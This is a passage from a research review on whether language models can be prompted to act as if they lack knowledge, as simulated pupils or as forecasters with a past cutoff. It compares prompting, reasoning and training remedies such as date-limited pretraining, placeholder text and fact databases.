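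This loss isn't simulated ignorance, because the expert prompts included no instruction to forget anything, and an expert should know more than average. The loss also affected all four subject areas of the test, whereas a model pretending that it is 2018 should still be able to answer questions about chemistry and history. So training on system prompts seems to strengthen a prompt's effect on the model without making that effect more precise.

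Some models in the study were trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Every persona improved these models' answers in reasoning, coding and science, whatever the persona's field. Hu and colleagues think that any long context triggers the reasoning these models learned in training. If so, describing a struggling pupil might also make such a model reason more about the problem. That would fit the finding by Senthil Kumar and colleagues that the weak and strong students simulated by o1 were almost equally accurate.

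### Conflicting results on reasoning and capability

Five studies compare stronger models with weaker ones, or more reasoning with less, and their results point in different directions.

| Task | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect date questions | Any changed answer | About 71% for DeepSeek-R1 and 14% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length |
| The same questions after filtering | Choosing the expected answer | Asking GPT-4o to think step by step lowered its score from 50.5% to 25.1% |
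| Forecasts | Scoring as badly as on unknown outcomes | Remaining gap of 0.086 for reasoning models and 0.064 for others |
| Simulated pupils in lessons | Keeping to a written profile | Stronger models did better, but more reasoning didn't help in conversation |
| Simulated pupils in a reading test | Matching real pupils' scores | Stronger models were further from the pupils |

The first row, from *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, looks like strong evidence that reasoning helps, because DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same pretrained model. The two differed much less on direct questions, where R1 scored about 84% and V3 about 79%. The paper concludes that indirect questions need causal reasoning, while direct ones mostly need recall.

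However, OpenAI's o3, the other reasoning model in that study, changed its answer on only 48% to 53% of the indirect items, which is about the rate for guessing. The low scores for models without reasoning are also doubtful, since GPT-4o did much better when Asai and colleagues retested it on filtered questions. They didn't retest either DeepSeek model, but they did test gpt-oss-120b, which *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) counts among open-weight reasoning models. With the basic instruction, gpt-oss-120b chose the expected answer 11 points more often than GPT-4o and 23 points more often than Llama 3.3 70B. This suggests that reasoning models have an advantage, but probably a much smaller one than the DeepSeek figures imply.

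The large drop in scores from step-by-step prompts is therefore surprising. Asking for a plan first lowered GPT-4o's score to 31.7%, and both kinds of prompt also lowered Llama's. On direct questions, however, thinking step by step raised GPT-4o's score from 64.7% to 71.0%. It also raised Llama's from 72.0% to 82.2% on the historical events, although a greater tendency to answer "no" could explain some of that gain.

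Asai and colleagues suspect that working through the steps brings up facts from after the cutoff. On a direct question, recalling an event's date helps the model recognize that the event falls after the cutoff. On the Tokyo question, recalling what happened to the Games puts "2021" into the text the model continues from. A model trained to reason has practised questioning and revising what it has written, which might explain why R1 did well where GPT-4o did worse. The extra instruction made almost no difference to gpt-oss-120b (61.2% with it, 61.6% without), perhaps because that model already reasons before answering. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

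The forecasting result from Li and colleagues is weaker evidence against reasoning than it seems. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the gaps were 0.097 for reasoning models and 0.067 for the others, though the reasoning models' explanations were slightly cleaner. But the comparison includes only three reasoning models, and Li and colleagues classed gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss model as non-reasoning. The three reasoning models also had training cutoffs of September 2024 or later, whereas three of the other six had cutoffs of June 2024 or earlier. All the outcomes the models were supposed to ignore came before April 2024, so the reasoning models had probably been trained on more text about them.

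A model can also have a larger remaining gap because it learned more about the outcomes in training, even if it follows the instruction better. Suppose one model has a Brier score of 0.05 without the instruction, 0.14 with it and 0.22 on outcomes that its training data couldn't include. The instruction closes 53% of the original gap and leaves 0.08. Another model scores 0.12, 0.17 and 0.23, so the instruction closes 45% of its gap and leaves 0.06. The first model follows the instruction better but has the larger remaining gap. The remaining gap matters to someone who wants a fair forecasting test, but the share closed is a better measure of whether reasoning helps a model follow the instruction.

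*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* compares GPT-5.5 with no reasoning and with high reasoning effort. Using the same model leaves fewer other explanations for any difference. With high effort, the simulated pupil broke its profile slightly less often on isolated questions, but more often in all three versions that included a conversation. More capable models generally did better, but that comparison is less fair because the researchers had chosen the test cases from failures of one of the models, GPT-5.3-chat.

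Balog and Bakken found the opposite trend for capability in their reading test. Average accuracy rose from 95.8% for GPT-4o mini to 97.4% for GPT-5.4, and from 97.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 98.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. These increases are small compared with the gap of nearly 30 points between the models and real pupils. Greater capability didn't solve the problem, but the results don't show that it made the problem much worse.

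Do and colleagues also report that more capable models were worse at simulating pupils with misconceptions. But they measured capability by how often a simulated pupil switched to the correct answer after hearing only that its answer was wrong. Their score for faithful simulation subtracts half of that rate, so part of the negative relationship comes from how the two scores are calculated.

In the product ratings studied by Lee and colleagues, the preference for real items with favourable records showed no clear trend with scale. It was 0.407 points in Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.348 in the smaller Flash-Lite, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. Across OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, it ranged from 0.188 to 0.388.

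### How far the standards explain the disagreement

Much of the disagreement about capability comes from the different standards of success. A written profile lists the methods the pupil knows, so models that follow instructions better have an advantage. The prompt "Answer as a typical 10-11 year old" leaves the model to decide how often to fail and on which questions. If it can't do that well, its answers reflect its own ability, and a stronger model gets a higher test score.

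If this is right, more specific instructions should help stronger models most. The reading test offers a little evidence for that, though from only two models. Balog and Bakken's more explicit prompt brought the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite much closer to the pupils' average but barely changed the older Llama 3.3 70B.

The standards explain the disagreement about reasoning less well. Step-by-step prompts and reasoning models gave opposite results on largely the same questions. Stricter scoring isn't responsible, because GPT-4o also fell from 56.7% to 28.6% when any changed answer counted. More effort from GPT-5.5 helped on isolated questions but hurt in conversation under the same standard. What the model reasons about seems to matter more. Reasoning can help it check an answer against a clear rule, but can also lead it to recall the forbidden fact or solve the problem that the pupil is supposed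 to get wrong.

Instruction training probably helps most when a prompt specifies exactly what the model should leave out and what it should still know. Without that training, a model may continue the instruction as document text. Instruction training is more likely to hinder when the prompt describes a person only in general terms, or when a teacher keeps asking questions that invite a helpful answer. In those cases, a pretrained model given a natural context, such as an old news report, might work better, but the studies of simulated conversation don't test whether this holds for missing knowledge.

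### An experiment to separate the causes

*StudentSim* (2026) summarises the competence paradox as a model's pretrained reasoning and its helpful habits both overriding the description of a weak student. These are different causes, and comparing fully trained assistants can't show how much each contributes.

The open-weight Olmo 3 models could help test how training affects pretended ignorance. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) studied how varied the answers were from 13 versions, each with 7 billion weights and all built from the same pretrained model. Some had gone through up to three stages: imitating example answers, DPO and training by reward. Others had gone straight from pretraining to training by reward, with separate versions for mathematics and for following instructions. Comparing the mathematics and instruction-following versions would come close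 to isolating the effects of rewarding correct answers and rewarding compliance with instructions, two aims that conflict when a model is told to pretend it doesn't know something.

Researchers could ask every version the same indirect questions about events it knows, once after a cutoff instruction and once after the opening of a news report from before the event. They could then measure how far each prompt moves the answer toward the one the model would give without that knowledge, as a share of the full distance. If assistant training is the main obstacle, the news report should work less well after the later stages, perhaps especially after DPO. If the version rewarded for mathematics reveals more of what it knows than the one rewarded for following instructions, the reward for being correct is a likely cause.

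The same models would allow a fairer test of whether reasoning helps. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* turned reasoning off in some versions, without changing their weights, by inserting an empty thinking section at the start of the reply. Comparing the reasoning versions with the ordinary assistants would be less fair, because the developers trained those assistants from a version that had already learned to reason.

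*Represented but misread* (2026) lists two other models with published versions from each training stage, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. The developers of Apertus trained it by reward before DPO instead of after, which would help show which of the two causes any change. But all these models are small, and the results might not hold for systems that know far more and follow instructions much better.

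## What is done when an instruction is not enough

Researchers who need a believable simulated pupil or a fair forecasting test can work around the problem without knowing its cause. Some strengthen the instruction, for example by training a model to answer "forgot" or by amplifying the effect of a system prompt. Others change what the model sees, what the prompt asks for, which model writes the answer, or what the training text contains. How well these methods work is also evidence about the three views.

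### Showing the model less text

Balog and Bakken used a reading test whose answers were in a text given to the model, so they could remove knowledge without changing the weights. In their two-stage simulator, the model first reads the text as a young pupil who can remember only a few facts, and writes down at most four short statements. The program then deletes the text, and the model answers from its statements alone. The limit of four comes from a psychological estimate of how many items an adult can hold in mind at once, and ten-year-olds probably manage no more. In another version, the model sees the question first and picks at most two statements that seem relevant, like a pupil scanning for the answer.

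The table shows how far each model's average was from the real pupils' average, in percentage points.

| | Plain persona | Four statements | Two statements, question first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.9 | 3.7 | 23.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 26.9 | 12.4 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1 | 9.6 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.7 | 12.9 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.5 | 3.1 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 29.8 | 9.1 | 28.1 |

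The four-statement version also produced a spread of scores closer to the pupils', with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.086 to 0.188, compared with at least 0.634 for the plain persona.

However, there is little sign that the simulated pupils failed for the same reasons as children. When Balog and Bakken changed correct answers to wrong ones at random, the spread of scores was almost as realistic as with four statements (0.102 against 0.093 for Llama, and 0.093 against 0.086 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite). The four statements did make the order of difficulty more realistic, which the random changes did not. The correlation with the real order rose from 0.179 to 0.297 for Llama and from 0.220 to 0.295 for Gemini, but random guessing did slightly better, at 0.319.

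Keeping four random statements from a list of twelve worked about as well as having the model select the four most important. The amount of text left out therefore seems to matter more than which statements the model predicts a child would remember. Balog and Bakken acknowledge that their model writes accurate statements, whereas a child might misremember the text or keep an irrelevant detail.

With the plain persona, the models still answered nearly everything correctly, but removing the information from the prompt lowered their scores a great deal, which fits the surface view. This method worked only because the information was in the prompt. A model's knowledge of the COVID-19 pandemic comes from pretraining, so deleting text from the prompt can't remove it. The closest equivalent is hiding the company's name in an earnings call, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o often recognised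 the company anyway.

### Asking for a prediction instead of a performance

Another approach uses the model's knowledge instead of trying to suppress it. In *HACHIMI-II*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) ask the model to predict what a particular pupil will do next, rather than to act as a weak pupil. This requires knowing the right method and where this pupil will depart from it.

In one example, a model simulates a pupil answering a word problem. A student walks between two towns 300 metres apart, going at 10 metres a minute and returning at 15, and the pupil must find the average speed. The correct answer is 12 metres a minute, because the 600 metres take 30 + 20 = 50 minutes. The pupil had answered 80% of 30 earlier questions correctly, but only 43% of the word problems. The model first uses this record to describe the pupil in the third person. It then predicts that the pupil will average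 the two speeds and get 12.5. Fixed rules turn this prediction into limits on the answer, such as a single step of reasoning and at most three sentences. Finally, the model writes an answer within those limits.

It answered 12.5, while three kinds of ordinary role-play all produced 12. The real pupil got the question wrong, but the dataset doesn't include the pupil's answer.

On a Brazilian school-leaving exam, real students averaged 39.4%, and students simulated with Jiang and colleagues' method averaged 38.4%. With ordinary role-play, the same model averaged about 80%, even when the prompt included the same description of each student. The weakest third of real students averaged 22%, compared with 15% under Jiang and colleagues' method and at least 78% under role-play.

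They attribute such gaps to the model's own competence leaking into the role. That doesn't explain their results on Chinese third-grade mathematics questions, where the role-played pupils got only about 50% right and real pupils got 83%. The more general problem with role-play seems to be that the model doesn't turn a description of a pupil into the right level of performance.

Predicting individual answers is also much harder than matching an average. On the Chinese questions, the method correctly predicted whether a pupil would be right or wrong in 75% of cases. Predicting that every pupil would be right would have been correct in 83%.

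Jiang and colleagues also used transcripts of real tutoring. Where a pupil made a mistake in sessions with human tutors, their method made the same kind of mistake 31.5% of the time, compared with 17.2% for the best role-play. In a smaller set of sessions with an AI tutor, the figures were 56.5% and 11.0%. But the method also made many mistakes that the pupils didn't make. Judging by the published scores, only about a quarter of its mistakes in the AI-tutor sessions matched a real one.

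Describing the pupil in the third person wasn't enough by itself. Most of the benefit came from predicting in advance how the pupil would handle each question and what they would get wrong. Without that step, the average on the Brazilian exam rose from 38.4% to 80.2%, although the model still had the third-person description.

This is evidence against the strongest claims about what prompting can't do. The method uses only prompts and fixed rules, without changing the weights, so the failure that Do and colleagues called intrinsic to simulating students by prompting seems to depend on the kind of prompt. But the method doesn't remove the model's knowledge. The model may work out the right answer and then write a different one, which is fine for testing a tutor but may not work for forecasts. A model could try to predict what a well-informed person in March 2019 would have said about Wimbledon,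 but hindsight could influence that prediction too. Jiang and colleagues also had each pupil's earlier answers to work from, and a real forecaster's past forecasts might serve the same purpose.

### Training on a real person's mistakes

*StudentSim* puts the learner's record into the weights instead of the prompt. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Illinois trained a small assistant, Qwen3 4B, on the pooled records of 100 to 200 learners in one subject, then trained a separate copy on the records of each of 60 individuals. There were about 1,000 records per person in chess, 73 in English writing and 153 in mathematics.

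In the table, "match" measures how well the simulator reproduces what the person did, such as the share of chess positions where it chose the player's actual move. "Correction" measures how well it reaches the right answer after a tutor's explanation. GPT-5.4 received each person's profile in its prompt.

| | Match, GPT-5.4 | Match, StudentSim | Correction, GPT-5.4 | Correction, StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
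| Chess | 0.232 | 0.515 | 0.719 | 0.907 |
| English writing | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.595 | 0.642 |
| Mathematics | 0.612 | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.918 |

Training clearly helped in chess, but much of the advantage may come from learning how people play in general. Maia2, a program that predicts human moves from a player's rating alone, scored 0.454. In mathematics, training on real records improved the match by less than three points compared with a prompt.

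The correction scores are weak evidence of ignorance, because the simulator gets credit for reaching the right answer whether or not the real student would have. By Do and colleagues' standard, a simulated pupil that corrects every mistake as soon as a tutor speaks might be a bad simulation.

The team also used a simulated student to train a chess tutor. Expert players found no misleading error in 90.5% of its explanations, compared with 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. But the first tutor's training also penalised it for describing the board wrongly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the simulated student.

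These simulators began as an assistant, so assistant training evidently doesn't prevent a model from reproducing a weaker player's moves. The experiment doesn't show whether a pretrained model would have been a better starting point.

### Letting one model write and another choose

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* tries to combine the realism of a pretrained model with the judgement of an assistant. The pretrained model writes several possible replies, and the assistant picks one without rewriting it. This is meant to avoid replies that wander off the subject or lose track of what the simulated person wanted, which pretrained models sometimes produce.

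The pairs scored almost the same as pretrained models on MAUVE, the measure of similarity to human messages, but they better reproduced the order in which people make requests and give information. For sequences of three such moves, the divergence from human conversations was 0.280 for the pair, 0.325 to 0.331 for pretrained models, and 0.321 to 0.389 for assistants. An assistant did less harm when it only chose between replies, which supports the assistant-training view about conversational habits, but the result doesn't test whether a model can act as if it lacks knowledge.

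*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* describes an idea for an extension in which the supervising model would estimate how likely a person with a given background is to know a fact. It would then accept, with that probability, a reply that uses the fact. Otherwise it would ask for another reply, with an added instruction not to use the fact. The paper gives no results for this extension.

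The idea depends heavily on that added instruction, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose 30% of people like the simulated person know a certain fact, but the pretrained model uses it in 90% of its replies. If the supervisor accepts 30% of those replies and the instruction has no effect on the new attempts, the fact will appear in 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.10) = 73% of the final replies. Getting close to 30% requires the model to follow the instruction to ignore the fact, so the original problem remains. The supervisor could instead decide once whether the person knows the fact and, if not, reject every reply that uses it. This would bring the share close to 30%, but each reply from a simulated person who doesn't know the fact would take ten attempts on average.

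A veto also works only on leaks that the supervisor can see, so it would do little against surface compliance.

### Keeping facts out of the weights

Developers can also try to prevent a model from storing the facts during pretraining. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other named things in the pretraining text with placeholders such as "PERSON184". Each name kept the same placeholder throughout a document, so a model could still learn how sentences fit together, but not facts such as where Barack Obama was born. For each model trained this way, they trained another of the same design on the original text for comparison.

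At a size of 1.7 billion weights, the ordinary model answered 34.7% of one set of factual questions from memory, and the model trained on placeholders answered 3.9%. When the prompt included a text with the answer, the placeholder model scored 48.5% and the ordinary model 43.2%. The names in the test questions were also replaced, which would make many of them unanswerable from memory, but the reported average over two sets of memory questions was 2.9% with or without the replacement.

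Continuing to train an ordinary model on text with placeholders had much less effect, lowering its average on the memory questions from 34.1% to 28.5%. Once a model has stored facts, more training on text that leaves them out apparently doesn't remove most of them. Replacing only half of the names from the start of training still left the score at 20.9%, which fits the idea that repetition makes facts hard to keep out.

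The training did little harm to general ability compared with the twin. In a pair of models with about a billion weights, the one trained with placeholders averaged 65.8% on a set of language tests, and the one trained without them averaged 64.4%. But Meta's own version of the same model reached 68.5%, and Cohen and colleagues used at most 20 billion tokens of text. They also fine-tuned every model for each test, so it isn't clear that the results would hold for a large assistant.

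Such a model has too little knowledge for most simulations, in which the persona lacks some facts but knows many others. A researcher would have to put everything the persona knows into the prompt.

Storing facts in a database offers more control over what a model knows. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) extracted 54.6 million facts from Wikipedia, such as Napoleon's date of birth, and trained small models to look them up while writing. The facts appeared in the training text, but the training didn't reward the models for predicting them, so it did less to make the models memorise them.

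If a model keeps facts in a database, a user can make it forget one by deleting the entry. On a test with fictitious authors, a model whose entries had been deleted was statistically indistinguishable from one that had never had them, and its other abilities didn't suffer. In biographies written by a model with 382 million weights, 31.9% of claims were correct with the database and 12.8% without it.

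However, the separation was incomplete. On another test, which asked for the missing word in a factual statement, the same model scored 58.1% with the database and 38.5% without it. Some of the correct answers without the database may be good guesses, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some factual knowledge remains in the weights.

Invented authors are also an easy case, because nothing else in the database depends on them. By contrast, deleting an entry about the postponement of the Tokyo Games would leave another entry that gives 2021 as the year they were held. If every entry recorded when people first knew the fact, a user could hide all facts learned after a chosen date. A search filter could then replace the prompted cutoff, but only for facts that the weights don't also contain.

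### Training only on text from before a date

A model trained only on text from before a certain date comes closest to true ignorance of what came later. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project that trains models on Polish text from before 1918, says such a model "has no posterior knowledge to suppress".

Much of this work comes from finance. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) points out that tests of market efficiency assume prices reflect only what people knew at the time. Most researchers also have too little recent price data to test a method on that alone, so they need models they can test on older data.

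There are two main ways to make such models. Yan and colleagues trained twelve models from scratch, each taking about 100 billion tokens and 2,000 hours on a single high-end chip. They also took the instruction-training examples from documents of the same year. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained one model on text in order of date and saved a copy at the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. This takes less computation, but the early copies are trained on much less text than the late ones.

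The largest model from Kelly and colleagues has 4 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens. On seven tests of common sense and basic knowledge, it averaged 58.1%, compared with 69.2% for Google's Gemma 3 4B. The gap was small for everyday physical reasoning (78.9% against 80.0%) and large for easy science questions (54.4% against 81.8%). These scores are for the version whose training text ends in December 2024, which lacks very little recent text, so the date limit can't explain much of the gap. Kelly and colleagues conclude that avoiding later text reduces performance very little. They attribute the gap to the scale of training, which seems a more likely cause. Their instruction-trained version also met only 31.3% of simple requirements such as length limits, so it would be a poor replacement for a modern assistant.

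For earlier centuries, the shortage of text is a bigger obstacle. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) collected 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913 and trained a model with 7.24 billion weights on about two and a half passes over the collection. It answered 43.3% of easy science questions correctly, compared with 77.4% for a modern model about half its size. Some of that gap is appropriate, because a reader in 1913 would also have struggled with questions about later science.

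*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914 was much better at period style than a present-day model, though less coherent than GPT-4o. Training it cost about $1,440.

Later knowledge can still get into models trained on old texts. Luo and colleagues had to remove library stamps, catalogue numbers and modern editors' notes from their scanned books. A model trained by another group on London texts from 1800 to 1875 sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". Another model, with a cutoff of 1930, correctly names who was US president in 1936.

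Instruction training can also introduce modern knowledge, because developers usually take example answers from modern people or modern models. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues accepted an answer only if its words, apart from common ones like "the", came from a passage written before 1914. However, a modern model, Claude Opus, wrote the first 1,000 questions, which people then checked.

Researchers tested the knowledge cutoffs of several historical models by measuring the probability each model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The historical models assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoffs, while the results for a modern Llama model stayed fairly flat. Descriptions of newer events also use newer words, so unfamiliar language could account for part of the drop.

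Models trained only on text up to a set date could provide the comparison that studies of prompting lack. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) suggests comparing such models, with cutoffs as early as 1999, with ordinary ones of similar size to estimate how much later knowledge helps. But the ordinary models are also more capable, so the difference would reflect both later knowledge and greater ability.

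A comparison within one series of models would be cleaner. A researcher could tell Yan and colleagues' 2024 model to answer as if it were 2018, then compare its answers with those of their 2018 model, which has the same design and amount of training. In the notation of the first section, the 2024 model gives P and the 2018 model gives something close to Q. Following the selection view, the researcher could also replace the instruction with the opening of a 2018 news report. These models are small, so a failure might only mean that they follow instructions badly, and a success might not hold for a large assistant, which has stored far more knowledge.

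### Using only events the model has not seen

For testing forecasts, Li and colleagues recommend abandoning simulated ignorance and using only questions whose outcomes came after the model's training cutoff, so that no instruction is needed. This is already common practice, and they note that several recent forecasting benchmarks have dropped older questions without explaining why.

The main drawback is a shortage of questions, which is worst for newly released models because they have the latest cutoffs. A fair comparison of several models can use only questions about events after the latest of their cutoffs. GPT-5.1 could be tested on events from late 2024, for example, but a comparison with DeepSeek-V3.2, which has a later cutoff, would have to leave those events out.

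Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 suitable questions are settled each month and that two models' training data ended six months ago. That gives 120 questions on which to compare them. If the difference between their Brier scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the average difference is 0.2 ÷ √120 = 0.018. A real difference of 0.02 between the models would be hard to distinguish from chance, which is why researchers are tempted to test models on older questions from the archives.

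The method also depends on knowing the cutoff. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model's stated cutoff can differ from its effective one, and OpenAI has given two different dates for GPT-4 Turbo. Leaving a few months between the cutoff and the first question would reduce the risk from a wrong date, but would leave even fewer questions.

New questions can show how well a model forecasts now, but not what an economist would have expected in 2007 or how a customer would react to an unfamiliar brand. A model trained only on older text is a more direct way to simulate the economist. The customer is harder to simulate because people who have never heard of a brand live at the same time as people who have, so no cutoff date separates what the two groups know.
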